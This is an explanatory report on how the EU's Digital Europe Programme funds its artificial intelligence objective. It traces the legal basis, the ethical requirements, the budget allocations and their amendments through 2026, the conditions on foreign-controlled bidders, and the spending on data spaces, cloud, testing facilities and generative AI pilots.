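# The artificial intelligence objective of the EU's Digital Europe Programme and how its money is spent

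## What the AI objective may pay for and who decides

The Digital Europe Programme (DIGITAL) is a European Union programme that pays for putting digital technology to use in companies and public bodies from 2021 to 2027. The EU funds research separately, through Horizon Europe. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, set up DIGITAL in April 2021 through *Regulation (EU) 2021/694* (2021). In the recitals, which give the reasons for the Regulation, the lawmakers wrote that supercomputing, cybersecurity and AI had become "sufficiently mature to move beyond the research phase" and that the EU should now deploy them at scale.

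The two funds overlap, because Horizon Europe also covers pilots, testing and some deployment before a product reaches the market. Annex III of the Regulation describes how DIGITAL takes up technologies from Horizon Europe as they mature. As a rule of thumb, Horizon Europe suits a team that wants to invent a better method for reading medical scans, while DIGITAL is the better fit for a group of hospitals that wants to start using such a method.

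The Regulation divides DIGITAL into specific objectives, each with its own budget. The first five were high-performance computing, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, advanced digital skills, and the deployment and best use of digital capacities. In September 2023 the Chips Act, a law to strengthen the European semiconductor industry, added semiconductors as a sixth. The AI objective is Specific Objective 2. The law calls it "Artificial Intelligence", though the Commission, the EU's executive, often calls it "cloud, data and AI".

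The Digital Europe Programme also funds AI-related work outside its AI objective. Specific Objective 1 covers supercomputers, and Specific Objective 4 covers courses for AI specialists. Specific Objective 5 covers help for public bodies that want to adopt AI, along with the European Digital Innovation Hubs (EDIHs), regional centres that help small firms and public bodies with digital technology. In *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025), Parliament and the Council added AI factories (supercomputing centres for AI) and the much larger AI gigafactories to the programme under Specific Objective 1.

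### Four aims and three kinds of action

Article 5(1) of the Regulation gives the AI objective four operational objectives:

- to build up core AI capacities and knowledge in the EU, including good data, ways of exchanging it, and libraries of algorithms;
- to open those capacities to businesses, especially small firms and start-ups, and to civil society, non-profit organisations, universities, research institutions and public administrations;
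- to strengthen and connect testing and experimentation facilities (TEFs), where developers try AI products in realistic conditions before sale;
- to develop commercial applications and production systems, shorten the time from innovation to market, and encourage the use of AI in areas of public interest.

Almost any project that helps an organisation adopt AI could fit under the last of these, so Article 5(1) gives officials few grounds for rejecting a project. It does require that AI products and data resulting from the funding respect privacy and security by design and comply with data protection law.

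Annex I lists three kinds of action for the AI objective. The first is common European data spaces, shared sets of rules, formats and services that organisations in one sector use to exchange data. These spaces should be open to public and private bodies, use open and machine-readable formats, and become a source of data for AI systems. The second is common libraries of algorithms, which any European user should be able to access on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms". The recitals give examples of these algorithms, from simple classification to speech recognition and drone navigation.

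The remaining kind of action is investing with the Member States in test facilities for sectors such as health, transport, manufacturing, security and finance. According to the European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025* (2026), an unofficial text that combines the original with two amendments, DIGITAL covers 50% of the cost of upgrading these facilities for generative AI, and Member States may cover the other 50%.

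The Annex carries less legal weight than the article. Under Article 17, only actions that contribute to the objectives in the body of the Regulation can receive money. The Commission only has to take the Annex into account when it draws up a work programme, the decision that lists the actions to fund and their budgets. The Annex states that actions under the objective "shall include" the three kinds, which leaves room for others. The Commission can also amend the Annex through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within two months.

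### How cloud computing came in

Cloud-to-edge infrastructure means computing spread from large data centres to machines close to where data are produced. Neither Article 5 nor the AI entry in Annex I mentions it. Elsewhere, the Regulation mentions cloud computing as a training subject under Specific Objective 4 and in a recital that quotes an older Commission paper on digitising industry.

Cloud-to-edge infrastructure entered the AI objective through the first work programme, the European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2021-2022* (2021). The Commission relied on the European data strategy of 2020, which had announced one large project to join data spaces with a federation of "energy-efficient and trustworthy cloud-to-edge infrastructures". It set aside a single sum for data spaces and the infrastructure beneath them. The cloud topics included middleware (software to connect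 different providers' clouds), large pilots of cloud-to-edge services, and a marketplace for such services. The Commission kept the link in the 2025–2027 work programme, where data spaces rest on cloud-to-edge infrastructure and supply the data for AI.

The justification is therefore that AI needs data, and data spaces need computers to run on. Article 5(1) covers data resources and the mechanisms for exchanging them, so this seems a fair reading for infrastructure that carries data spaces, but a weaker one for general cloud services that anyone might buy. The Commission could have strengthened the case by adding cloud to Annex I, but the European Union's consolidated text of September 2023 lists the Chips Act as the only amendment up to then. In December 2025 Parliament and the Council added cloud by name to the aims of another fund, the Connecting Europe Facility, which pays for transport,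 energy and digital networks, but they left Article 5 unchanged.

### The ethical requirements

Under Article 5(2), the Commission must set out ethical requirements in the work programmes for the AI objective, taking account of the recommendations of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of outside experts it appointed in 2018. Calls, tenders and grant agreements must include the relevant requirements. Article 5(3) extends the ethical requirements to every action under the objective, whichever body runs it.

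In the first work programme, the European Commission promised to promote "trustful" AI and referred readers to its 2019 communication *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* for the meaning of the word. The communication lists seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. These standards are broad, and an official can hardly check a project for "transparency" unless the call or the grant agreement also explains what the recipient has to show.

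The Commission carries out checks "where appropriate", and it may suspend, reduce or end the funding of an action that breaks the requirements. Enforcement is hard to see from outside, because Article 5(2) does not require the Commission to publish the checks or their results, and the official indicators for the AI objective do not cover checks or breaches. The Regulation and the work programmes therefore do not show whether the Commission has ever cut a grant on ethical grounds. Finding out would mean checking the Commission's records on individual grants.

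### From the Regulation to a signed grant

Six decisions lie between the law and a payment to, say, a hospital or a software firm.

1. The Regulation. Parliament and the Council set the aims, the total for seven years and the split among the specific objectives. Each objective's share is an indicative allocation, a sum that the Regulation names but from which the yearly budget may depart. For the AI objective it has stood at €1.76 billion since early 2025, when the European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act changed the figure.

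2. The seven-year budget. The multiannual financial framework caps EU spending by broad category for 2021–2027. The Council adopted it in December 2020, four months before the Regulation, and the lawmakers gave DIGITAL the same lifetime.

3. The yearly budget. Parliament and the Council vote on the money for each year, with a numbered entry, or budget line, for each objective. The AI objective has line 02 04 03. At this point the Commission may propose to depart from the indicative allocation, for example because a new technology has appeared.

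4. The work programme. The Commission drafts it and puts it to a committee of Member State representatives, who vote by qualified majority. If they reject the draft, the Commission cannot adopt it as it stands unless an appeal committee, also made up of Member States, overturns the result. The actions in it must not crowd out private finance.

5. The call or tender. The Commission invites applications for grants, or offers for a contract to supply goods or services. An evaluation committee, which may include outside experts, judges the grant applications on such things as the maturity of the project, the soundness of the plan and the lack of market finance.

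6. The grant agreement or contract. With its signature the EU makes a commitment, a legal promise to pay, before the money goes out. Payments can follow over several years, and the Regulation allows for budget entries after 2027 to finish what is still open. Commitments in a given year and payments in that year are therefore different figures.

The word "indicative" matters at the third step, because the AI objective is not certain to receive the amount given in the Regulation. In a statement annexed to the European Parliament's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2024), the Commission gave a sum for the objective in 2025–2027 after moving €65 million from it to cybersecurity. It said even this new sum was "without prejudice" to its powers in the yearly budget procedure.

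Work programmes also change after they are published. The European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025* (2025) dates from 28 March 2025. The Commission amended it that October, and again on 19 March 2026 through its *Annex to the Commission Implementing Decision amending Implementing Decision C(2025) 1839* (2026). The Commission's page of work programmes also lists amendments to the 2023–2024 edition from March 2024, September 2024 and May 2025, the last after the period had ended. Anyone who quotes a budget from a work programme should check that page first. The version that combines the 2025–2027 text with its amendments is convenient to read, but the Commission warns that it has no legal standing.

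The October 2025 amendment shows how much discretion the Commission has. It cut the budgets of several actions and cancelled two strands of work to free money for newer priorities. The European Commission's *Digital Europe Programme amended to accelerate the Commission’s digital ambitions* (2025) announced that DIGITAL would now contribute to AI gigafactories. Parliament and the Council wrote gigafactories into the Regulation only in December, more than two months later. The Member States' committee is a check on such changes, but in practice the Commission controls the drafting from the third step to the fifth.

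The Commission also runs most of the spending itself. Under Article 5(3), the AI objective operates "primarily through direct management", which means that the Commission or one of its executive agencies handles the calls, contracts and payments. Under indirect management, the Commission entrusts those tasks to a partner. The supercomputing objective is managed mainly this way, through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body that pools EU and national money. "Primarily" allows exceptions for the AI objective. The Commission planned to put €63 million of the objective's €267 million under indirect management for 2021, and nothing for 2022. Its latest plan has none for 2025 or 2026 and about €74 million for 2027.

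The form of the funding has departed further from the law. Article 14 describes procurement, in which the EU buys something, as "a primary form" of funding for the programme, but the 2021–2022 work programme allocated €435 million for grants and €144 million for procurement under the AI objective. Grants normally cover only part of a recipient's costs. Most AI topics in the 2025–2027 work programme cover 50%, with 75% for small firms in a few cases.

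### Conditions on foreign-controlled bidders

Organisations can take part if they are in the EU or in an associated country, which is one that has an agreement with the EU to join the programme. Article 12(6) lets the Commission attach conditions for organisations in associated countries and for those in the EU that are controlled by a third country or its nationals, such as the Irish subsidiary of an American cloud company. Where security reasons justify it, the work programme can make their participation in some or all actions under the AI objective depend on meeting requirements that protect classified information and the essential security interests of the EU and its Member States. The work programme must specify those requirements.

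Article 12(6) is milder than Article 12(5), which allows the Commission to exclude such organisations and at first applied only to cybersecurity. In the 2021 recitals, lawmakers expected exclusions under the AI objective only "in exceptional cases". Conditions under Article 12(6) have been fairly common. The first work programme applied them to a set of topics across three sections, including the cloud and data space sections, and the current one applies them to "some topics" in the AI chapter.

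The European Commission's reasoning is mainly about data. A foreign surveillance law that applies to a cloud provider can also reach its subsidiaries in the EU, allowing a foreign intelligence agency to obtain European data without the knowledge of the people concerned. The Commission concedes that European-controlled companies with a branch abroad can receive such demands too, but argues that companies headquartered abroad face a conflict between two legal systems that those headquartered in the EU do not. This is a reasonable argument for placing conditions on projects that store or move sensitive data, but a weaker one for projects that handle only public data.

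The Chips Act extended the rule in Article 12(6) to semiconductors, but the Cyber Solidarity Act then rewrote the paragraph and left them out. In October 2025 the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2025/38* (2025) treated the omission as an obvious error and restored them. The rule covered the AI objective throughout these changes.

Parliament and the Council made a more important change in December 2025. They gave DIGITAL a new general aim of supporting dual-use projects (those with both civilian and military uses), and extended the outright exclusion in Article 12(5) to actions on technologies with dual-use potential under any specific objective. Such exclusions must be proportionate and strictly necessary, but they may also cover access to whatever the project builds. Under the AI objective, a foreign-controlled firm could previously expect conditions at worst,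 but it can now be barred. In its introduction to the work programme as amended in March 2026, the Commission still applies Article 12(6) to AI topics and reserves Article 12(5) for cybersecurity.

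## Working out how much money the objective has

The Regulation, the work programmes and the yearly budget give different figures for the AI objective's funding. The figures differ for good reasons but are easy to mix up.

### The allocation from 2018 to 2025

In 2018 the Commission proposed €9.2 billion for DIGITAL. The European Parliament's *Proposal for a regulation establishing the Digital Europe Programme 2021-2027*, which tracks the law's progress, puts the AI share at €2.5 billion, second only to supercomputing. Parliament backed the €9.2 billion total in December 2018. In July 2020 the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet, cut the programme to €7.588 billion. The 2021 law gave €2,061.956 million of that to the AI objective.

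In the final split, each objective received 17.5% less than in the 2018 proposal, so AI kept its 27% share of the programme. The negotiators seem to have scaled the proposal down without reconsidering its priorities.

The European Parliament gives these totals both in current prices and in 2018 prices, which leave out later inflation. The 2018 proposal was €9.2 billion in current prices and €8.2 billion in 2018 prices, and the reduced programme was €7.588 billion and €6.8 billion. Comparing €9.2 billion with €6.8 billion mixes the two price bases and overstates the cut, at 26%. The figures below are in current prices.

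The Chips Act changed the split in September 2023. The new sums are in the consolidated text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/694 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021).

| Objective (€ million) | 2018 proposal | 2021 law | After the Chips Act | Change from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. High-performance computing | 2,700 | 2,226.9 | 2,019.9 | −207 (−9%) |
| 2. Artificial intelligence | 2,500 | 2,062.0 | 1,664.0 | −398 (−19%) |
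| 3. Cybersecurity | 2,000 | 1,649.6 | 1,399.6 | −250 (−15%) |
| 4. Advanced digital skills | 700 | 577.3 | 507.3 | −70 (−12%) |
| 5. Deployment and interoperability | 1,300 | 1,072.2 | 1,002.2 | −70 (−7%) |
| 6. Semiconductors | none | none | 1,575.0 | +1,575 |
| Total | 9,200 | 7,588.0 | 8,168.0 | +580 |

### Who paid for the semiconductor money

The new semiconductor objective needed €1,575 million. The lawmakers added €580 million to the programme and took the other €995 million from the five older objectives. The AI objective lost €398 million, 40% of the amount taken, although it had held only 27% of the programme's budget. A proportional cut like the one in 2020 would have taken about €270 million from it.

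The AI objective's share of DIGITAL fell from 27% to 20%. This was partly because the programme's total budget grew. Even if the objective's allocation had stayed the same, its share would have fallen to 25%.

The €398 million cut was 19% of the AI objective's original allocation, but 28% of the money not yet assigned when the Chips Act passed. By then the Commission had assigned €642 million to the objective in its work programme for 2021–22, which left about €1.42 billion for the remaining five years.

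The amended Article 9 sets out the new sums without explaining why AI should lose the most. The European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2023-2024* (2023) makes a general case for spending more on digital capacity, on the grounds that Russia's war against Ukraine had exposed weaknesses in the EU's digital supply chains. This is a reason to support chips, but it does not settle which objective should be cut to fund them. The size of the AI objective does not explain the choice either, since supercomputing was larger and lost only 9%.

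Money for semiconductors may eventually help AI, which runs on chips, but this is a weak defence of the cut because the help would come late. The semiconductor objective pays for things like pilot production lines, a design platform and investment in chip companies, which may help European AI developers in the 2030s but do little for a hospital that wants to use a diagnostic tool now. A better defence is that such a hospital may also be able to get help under Specific Objective 5, which lost the smallest share of its budget.

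The Cyber Solidarity Act replaced the Chips Act figure with €1.76 billion, which is roughly €100 million higher. The increase seems puzzling because the Commission had moved €65 million from the AI objective to cybersecurity. The most likely explanation is that the yearly budgets had been giving AI more than the 2023 allocation, and lawmakers raised the legal figure to match. The work programmes also support this explanation, as the sums below show.

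Lawmakers have twice replaced the €2 billion figure for the objective. The €1.66 billion figure, from the consolidated text of September 2023, is also out of date, but it is easier to mistake for the current one because that text is still online. The EU's page for the Regulation lists the version of 23 December 2025 as current.

### What the work programmes gave the objective

Each main work programme contains a table of spending by year and budget line. These are the sums for the AI objective.

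| Year | Version of the work programme | Planned (€ million) | Available (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | November 2021 | 267.4 | 267.4 |
| 2022 | November 2021 | 374.4 | 374.4 |
| 2023 | December 2023 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 2024 | December 2023 | 274.0 | 274.0 |
| 2025 | March 2025 | 212.6 | 186.5 |
| 2025 | October 2025 | 212.6 | 186.5 |
| 2026 | March 2025 | 161.4 | 171.4 |
| 2026 | October 2025 | 143.6 | 171.4 |
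| 2027 | March 2025 | 200.7 | 220.7 |
| 2027 | October 2025 | 188.2 | 220.7 |

In the early programmes, the European Commission gave a single total for each year, so the two columns are the same up to 2024. The available sums for all seven years total about €1,705 million, which is €41 million more than the Chips Act allocation and somewhat less than the current €1.76 billion. Administrative costs could explain part of the remaining gap, since Article 9 lets the Commission pay for audits, evaluations and computer systems out of the same money.

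The comparison is rough because the work programme sums can include contributions from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and the innovation hubs had a separate programme until 2023. The table also leaves out the later amendments to the 2023–24 programme. The last of them, the European Commission's *May 2025 Amendment to the Digital Europe Programme Work Programme 2023-2024* (2025), added new actions and widened others, so the final sums for those two years may differ from those in the table.

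For 2025–2027, the available sums total €578.6 million. They are the same in the official text that the European Commission (2025) adopted in March 2025 and in the unofficial copy that includes both later amendments. In the official amendment of March 2026, the Commission replaced several other tables but not this one, so the available sums are reliable. The planned sums for October 2025 come from the unofficial copy, the European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025-2027* (2026). For legal or audit purposes, it would be better to take them from the annex to the decision of 6 October 2025, which can be downloaded from the European Commission's page *Amendment of the Digital Europe Programme and work programme 2025-2027* (2025).

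The Commission misprinted the 2025 grants under the AI objective as "184.500.00" in the official original, and the error is also in the unofficial copy. The figure could mean €184.5 million or €18.45 million. With €184.5 million, the planned spending of all objectives over three years comes to €1,314.4 million, which nearly matches the €1,314.5 million total of the Commission's separate list of main spending items. The correct figure must therefore be €184.5 million.

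### Why planned and available sums differ

With the misprint corrected, the Commission planned to spend €212.6 million on the AI line in 2025 but had only €186.5 million available. It says in a footnote that it will cover any imbalance with "third country credits", which are contributions from non-EU countries that take part in the programme, such as Ukraine and Türkiye. Under Article 10, many of these contributions count as assigned revenue, which is income the EU must spend on a particular purpose, in addition to the voted budget.

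In 2026 and 2027, by contrast, the Commission originally left money unplanned: €10 million in the first of those years and €20 million in the second. Its plans for all three years came to €574.6 million, only €4 million less than the money available. It seems to have planned the AI objective's spending for the three years together and put more of it in the first year.

The available sums are a better measure of the objective's budget than the planned sums, because they do not change each time the Commission adds or drops an action. The planned sums are more useful to a company looking for calls to apply to.

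### The €1.3 billion that is not all for AI

The European Commission announced the 2025–2027 programme in *Commission to invest €1.3 billion in artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and digital skills* (2025). The title lists other fields besides AI, but they are easy to overlook. Digital Policy Alert (2025), a database that tracks digital regulation, left the other fields out of its headline, which presented the whole sum as an "investment in artificial intelligence".

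The full amount is €1,305.9 million for six objectives, of which the AI line has €578.6 million, or 44%. Some of the rest also helps AI, such as courses for specialists under the skills objective, but the rest also pays for digital identity wallets, electronic invoicing and a cybersecurity reserve. The full amount excludes the money that DIGITAL gives to the joint undertakings for supercomputers and chips and to the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre. With that money included, the programme has €3.2 billion for the three years.

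The same confusion can arise with single years. In December 2023, Agence Europe's *‘Digital Europe’, European Commission earmarks a budget of €762.7 million* (2023) gave the 2024 budget across the work programmes. The AI line was €274 million of that €762.7 million.

The spending described in a work programme's AI chapter also differs from the amount in its AI budget line. For 2023–24, the European Commission described €377 million of spending on AI, data spaces and cloud, while the AI line held €484.7 million. Much of the difference is the €68 million from the AI line that went to Destination Earth, a digital model of the planet.

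### What the AI objective lost in October 2025

The amendment of 6 October 2025 moved money within the last two years of the programme. The European Commission cancelled two strands of work, which the introduction to the work programme does not name. The Commission put AI gigafactories first among the newer priorities. Its list also included an alliance for connected and self-driving vehicles, more money for innovation hubs in associated countries, digital identity wallets, an investment platform for affordable housing, and work against disinformation.

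A comparison with the March 2025 original shows where the AI objective's planned spending fell.

| Planned on the AI line (€ million) | March 2025 | October 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants, 2026 | 97.0 | 84.4 | −12.6 |
| Procurement, 2026 | 64.4 | 59.2 | −5.2 |
| Grants, 2027 | 90.0 | 87.5 | −2.5 |
| Procurement, 2027 | 29.1 | 27.2 | −1.9 |
| Indirect management, 2027 | 81.6 | 73.6 | −8.1 |
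| Total | 362.1 | 331.8 | −30.3 |

The AI objective lost €30.3 million, or 8% of its planned budget for the two years. The 2025 figures stayed the same, presumably because that year's calls were already under way. The loss under indirect management matches the cut to Destination Earth, from €128 million to €120 million.

The Commission made the largest cut to the group of actions closest to the objective's title, which covers test facilities for generative AI, AI in public administration and healthcare, and test beds for virtual worlds. This group's budget fell 16%, from €104 million to €87.3 million, while data spaces and cloud lost about 4%. These are net figures. The Commission also added new topics to the AI chapter, including a platform for connected vehicles, so it must have cut older actions by more than the totals show.

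The Commission did not say in its announcement how much the gigafactories would receive, though the tables allow a guess. Planned spending in the main work programme fell by about €71 million across all objectives, while the money available stayed the same. The lower total already includes the other new priorities, which are in the main programme. If the whole €71 million went to gigafactories as DIGITAL's extra contribution, the AI objective would have supplied 42% of it. However, the Commission may have kept some of the money in reserve.

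The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) placed gigafactories under Specific Objective 1 that December, but its recitals on DIGITAL mention no change to the indicative allocations. The Commission would therefore normally have to move money between budget lines to spend savings from the AI objective on gigafactories. The Regulation also opened the Connecting Europe Facility to gigafactories, so money for them need not come from DIGITAL at all.

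The AI objective's budget is therefore a poor measure of how much the EU spends on AI. When the Commission moves €30 million from AI test facilities and data projects to computing centres for AI (gigafactories), the objective's budget shrinks, but total spending on AI stays the same. Whether the change is good depends on what holds European AI back. A shortage of computing power would be a reason to fund gigafactories, while slow adoption by hospitals and small firms would be a reason to leave the money where it was.

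### The smaller changes of March 2026

The amendment of March 2026 did not change the totals on the AI budget line. The European Commission mainly revised the content of some topics and the timetable for the remaining calls. It turned a topic on testing generative AI into a broader one worth €16 million, for test facilities in sectors that the four existing ones do not cover. Those four serve farming and food, manufacturing, health, and cities.

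Under the new timetable, two topics from the AI chapter, worth a total of €17.5 million, are in the second round of calls for 2026. Five more, worth €42.5 million, have a deadline in 2027. The Commission will therefore not choose a good part of the projects until the programme's last year.

The unofficial copy has two figures for data spaces and cloud, €192.8 million in the running text and €192.3 million in the table, because the Commission's amendment replaced the table but not the paragraphs before it. As of 18 August 2026, the Commission had listed no further amendment to the main programme.

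### From plans to commitments and payments

The yearly budget limits commitments and payments separately for every line. The work programmes list available sums of €171.4 million for 2026 and €220.7 million for 2027, which are the nearest equivalent to the limit on commitments. The work programmes have no equivalent to the limit on payments.

Even for commitments, the available sums are only estimates. The European Commission calls the programme's yearly amounts provisional and takes them from its financial programming, a forecast of future budgets. The figure for 2027 dates from March 2025, long before Parliament and the Council had to vote on that year's budget. Money can also move during the year. The European Commission's *Transfer of appropriations N° DEC 17/2025* (2025) shifted €16 million left over from administrative costs to the operating lines of several programmes, including DIGITAL.

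Payments come later still. One call with a 2027 deadline, for cloud-to-edge services, has a budget of €9 million and will fund three-year projects. The Commission might sign the grants in late 2027 or in 2028, and the last payments could follow in 2031. Article 9 also allows the Commission to split the commitment for a long project into yearly instalments, so the €9 million may not all appear in one year's accounts.

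Adding planned sums to commitments therefore counts the same money more than once. The €9 million is first a plan, then a commitment and finally a series of payments, so adding all three gives €27 million. To find how much the EU has promised under the AI objective, one should add up the commitments on line 02 04 03 in the accounts for closed years. For years still open, the available sums can be used instead, as long as the result is labelled an estimate.

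## Tracing where the money goes

The European Commission divides the AI chapter of the 2025–2027 work programme into five lines of spending. The budgets below include the amendments of October 2025 and March 2026.

| Line of spending | Budget (€ million) | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Data spaces and related services | 129.9 | Groups of companies, public bodies and research institutes |
| Cloud-to-edge infrastructure | 62.9 | Software contractors |
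| Carrying out the Apply AI strategy | 87.3 | Public administrations, hospitals, test facilities |
| Destination Earth | 120.0 | Three European space and weather organisations |
| European Digital Innovation Hubs | 272.2 | The hubs |
| Total | 672.3 | |

The first two lines total €192.8 million for data and cloud. The Apply AI strategy is the Commission's plan to speed up the use of AI in important sectors. The whole chapter is worth €672.3 million, more than the €578.6 million available on the AI budget line, because part of the money for the last two lines comes from other objectives.

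Grants are the easiest part of the spending to compare over time. The 2023–24 figures come from the version of the work programme that the European Commission adopted in December 2023. For 2021–22, the Commission set a single sum for data spaces and cloud, so there is no matching split.

| Grants in the calls (€ million) | 2023–24 | 2025–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 117.0 | 87.8 |
| Cloud-to-edge | 55.0 | 10.0 |
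| AI | 105.5 | 86.4 |

Grants fell in all three areas, even though the later programme runs for three years instead of two. Cloud grants fell by more than 80%, and most of the cloud money now goes to a contract for software called Simpl.

### Data spaces and Simpl

Organisations in a data space can use each other's data without giving up control of their own. The European Commission laid the groundwork for twelve data spaces in 2021–22 and is continuing with six in the current programme. These six cover cultural heritage, tourism, skills, manufacturing, public procurement and health. With a separate project for farming and food, they account for about €75 million of the €129.9 million.

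Health is the largest of these topics, at €22.5 million, and €17.5 million of that is for secure storage and computing for human genomes. The €15 million for cultural heritage funds a contract to develop the data space that grew out of Europeana, an online collection from European museums and libraries. The remaining €55 million of the data line pays for supporting services, including a portal for public data and tools that help companies report to regulators.

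DIGITAL covers all the costs of the Data Spaces Support Centre, which receives €10 million over three years. The centre promotes common standards, advises the people building data spaces and runs a website where they can find shared components.

Simpl is open-source middleware for linking clouds and data spaces. It consists of Simpl-Open, the software itself; Simpl-Labs, a place to try it out; and Simpl-Live, a set of installations in real data spaces. The Commission supports its use in eleven initiatives, including those for health, energy, mobility and languages.

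Simpl costs €52.9 million, which is 84% of the cloud-to-edge budget and almost six times as much as the current manufacturing topic. The Commission buys it through framework contracts from the first work programme, so users do not co-fund it. The argument for buying one product is that each sector would otherwise pay for its own connecting software, which would probably link less well with other sectors. The risk is that a large part of the data and cloud budget depends on one product being good enough for very different users.

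### The manufacturing data space and who pays for it

In the 2023–24 programme, the European Commission included deployment of the manufacturing data space in a €74 million round of grants that also covered nine other data topics. DIGITAL paid half of every participant's costs.

The current topic has a budget of €9 million and had a 2026 deadline. The European Commission plans to fund up to three projects, each with around €3 million over three years, to collect data from real factories for training generative AI. A model trained on this data might predict when a machine will fail or help to design a part. Applicants must name their sectors and partners and already have preliminary agreements to exchange data.

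That last condition makes sense because a manufacturer has little reason to hand valuable production data to a competitor. The Commission would prefer a trusted third party to store the data and train models on behalf of AI developers. It also suggests rewarding data providers with a share of the profits or co-ownership of the resulting products, but leaves the terms to the projects.

DIGITAL's funding rates apply to a project's eligible costs, meaning those the grant rules accept. Member States may add money within the EU's limits on subsidies to business. The split for €1 million of eligible costs in the current manufacturing topic is as follows.

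| Source of money | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| DIGITAL | €750,000 | €500,000 |
| Member State, at most | €100,000 | €250,000 |
| The firm, at least | €150,000 | €250,000 |

The higher DIGITAL rate does not raise the maximum public support for a small firm. In the skills data space, for example, DIGITAL pays 50% and the Member State may add 35%, so the ceiling is also 85%. But if the national government adds nothing, the small firm has to find €500,000 in the skills topic, compared with €250,000 in the manufacturing topic.

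These limits apply to economic activities. A university or public body doing non-economic work can have all its costs covered by DIGITAL and its Member State together. The rates also affect the size of a project, since a grant of €3 million supports €4 million of work if all the partners are small firms and €6 million if they are all large.

### Cloud-to-edge services

Apart from Simpl, the cloud-to-edge line has only €10 million. The European Commission has set aside €9 million of this for a network of small computing sites run with telecoms equipment. Placing computers close to users shortens delays, which matters when controlling machines, for example. Companies with experience in this field can apply in 2027. They must install sites in at least two Member States and show that customers can use equipment from different providers as one service.

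DIGITAL pays half, so the current €9 million grant supports about €18 million of work. The grant is better understood as a demonstration than as a serious contribution to the EU's target of 10,000 edge sites by 2030. In 2024 the Commission offered €30 million for a similar topic that also covered industrial sites. Another €25 million in 2023 was for a secure platform for the aeronautics and security industries and an office to spread the results of a large European cloud project.

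The last €1 million of the budget line pays for the secretariat of an industry alliance on processors and semiconductors, which has little to do with cloud services.

The EU cloud marketplace from the first work programme has no separate action in either of the two later ones. In the current programme, the Commission plans to connect Simpl to the marketplace, so the money for that work comes from Simpl's €52.9 million.

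### The testing facilities

The Commission set up the four existing testing and experimentation facilities under the first work programme to fill a gap between the laboratory and the market. A start-up, for instance, may have shown that its weeding robot works indoors but not that it can cope with mud, uneven ground and changing light. A testing facility offers a realistic site, specialist staff and methods for measuring performance.

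In 2023 the Commission funded a project to coordinate the four facilities, using part of an €18 million round of grants that also paid for virtual models of cities. In the introduction to the current programme, the Commission still writes that it is upgrading these facilities for generative AI, but since March 2026 the €16 million topic has been for a new facility in other sectors. The existing facilities can apply to take part, as can companies, universities and research organisations.

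The new facility will test products that have already worked in the laboratory, at levels six to eight on the nine-level technology readiness scale. Only developers with headquarters in the EU or an associated country will have access. The facility will also help national regulatory sandboxes that lack suitable equipment. In these sandboxes, companies try out AI systems under the authorities' supervision.

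The funding is more generous than for the manufacturing data space. DIGITAL and the Member States each pay half, so public money can cover the full cost, while a large firm in the manufacturing topic must pay at least a quarter itself. Full public funding is reasonable for a site that many companies share, but it makes the facility dependent on national governments. Applicants must say in their proposals where the national half will come from, and plan how the facility will keep running once public funding ends.

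### Generative AI and the Apply AI strategy

The new testing facility is one of six topics that share the €87.3 million for the Apply AI strategy.

| Topic | Budget (€ million) | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI in public administration | 22.8 | 2025 and 2026 |
| Test beds for virtual worlds | 17.0 | 2026 |
| New testing facility | 16.0 | 2027 |
| AI in medical imaging | 14.4 | 2026 |
| AI-based image screening | 9.0 | 2026 |
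| Virtual human twins | 8.1 | 2027 |
| Total | 87.3 | |

Funding for generative AI began before 2025. The 2023–24 programme supported an alliance for language technologies and an open-source European foundation model, a general model that others can adapt to their own needs. The newer topics focus more on using such models.

The largest topic will fund three or four pilot projects in public administrations, each with €5–7 million of EU money. A pilot might build a chatbot that helps people apply for benefits, or a tool that explains how to start a business. The public bodies receive the grants and buy the AI systems from suppliers, so much of the money should end up with technology companies. Members of a group that wins a grant cannot bid for its contracts. The remaining €1.8 million will help other administrations copy the successful pilots.

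The European Commission requires the pilots to use models from European companies or laboratories, based on the Regulation's aim of strengthening AI capacities in the EU. The rule gives European developers customers, but it also prevents an administration from choosing a foreign model that works better for its purpose.

News reports can make the funding for the public administration pilots look larger than it is. Agence Europe's *Commission launches several calls for projects to accelerate deployment and application* reports that the calls of 15 April 2025 include €55 million for generative AI in public administration and farming and food, among other things. The topics in the work programme add up to that amount, but only €21 million is for the public administration pilots. The rest is €15 million for farming and food data, €10 million for the Data Spaces Support Centre, €8 million for compliance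 tools and €1 million for the semiconductor alliance.

Health receives €31.5 million of the Apply AI money. The medical imaging topic will fund one project to test AI tools in several hospitals and put them to use. The tools must combine scans with other data, such as laboratory results or genetic information. The project will build on Cancer Image Europe, a DIGITAL-funded platform for sharing cancer scans.

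The screening topic is for medical centres that have scanners but few specialists. An AI system in the cloud would examine each scan and send suspicious cases to a qualified doctor, who would check the finding and decide what to do. The Commission will fund up to two pilots. It wants evidence on cost as well as accuracy, because a lack of such evidence is one reason hospitals rarely use AI.

The screening call opened in April 2026 and closed on 1 October. The European Commission's *Commission makes €63.2 million available to support AI innovation in health* (2026) announced it with six other calls. Only €9 million of the €63.2 million was for AI screening. The other calls covered areas such as health records, digital skills and online safety for children.

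The virtual human twins topic pays for checking computer models of a patient's organs or diseases and spreading their use. The two test beds for virtual worlds have less to do with AI. One will serve industry, and the other will serve areas such as education and culture. Each will have sites in at least three countries. They will mainly test virtual and extended reality, and the Commission mentions AI only as one of several technologies they might use. Counting their full €17 million as AI spending would be misleading.

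The AI-on-Demand platform, an online service for sharing AI tools and other resources, has no topic of its own in either of the two later programmes. The Commission asks the new testing facility and the public administration projects to work with it, so any money the platform gets from them is part of their budgets.

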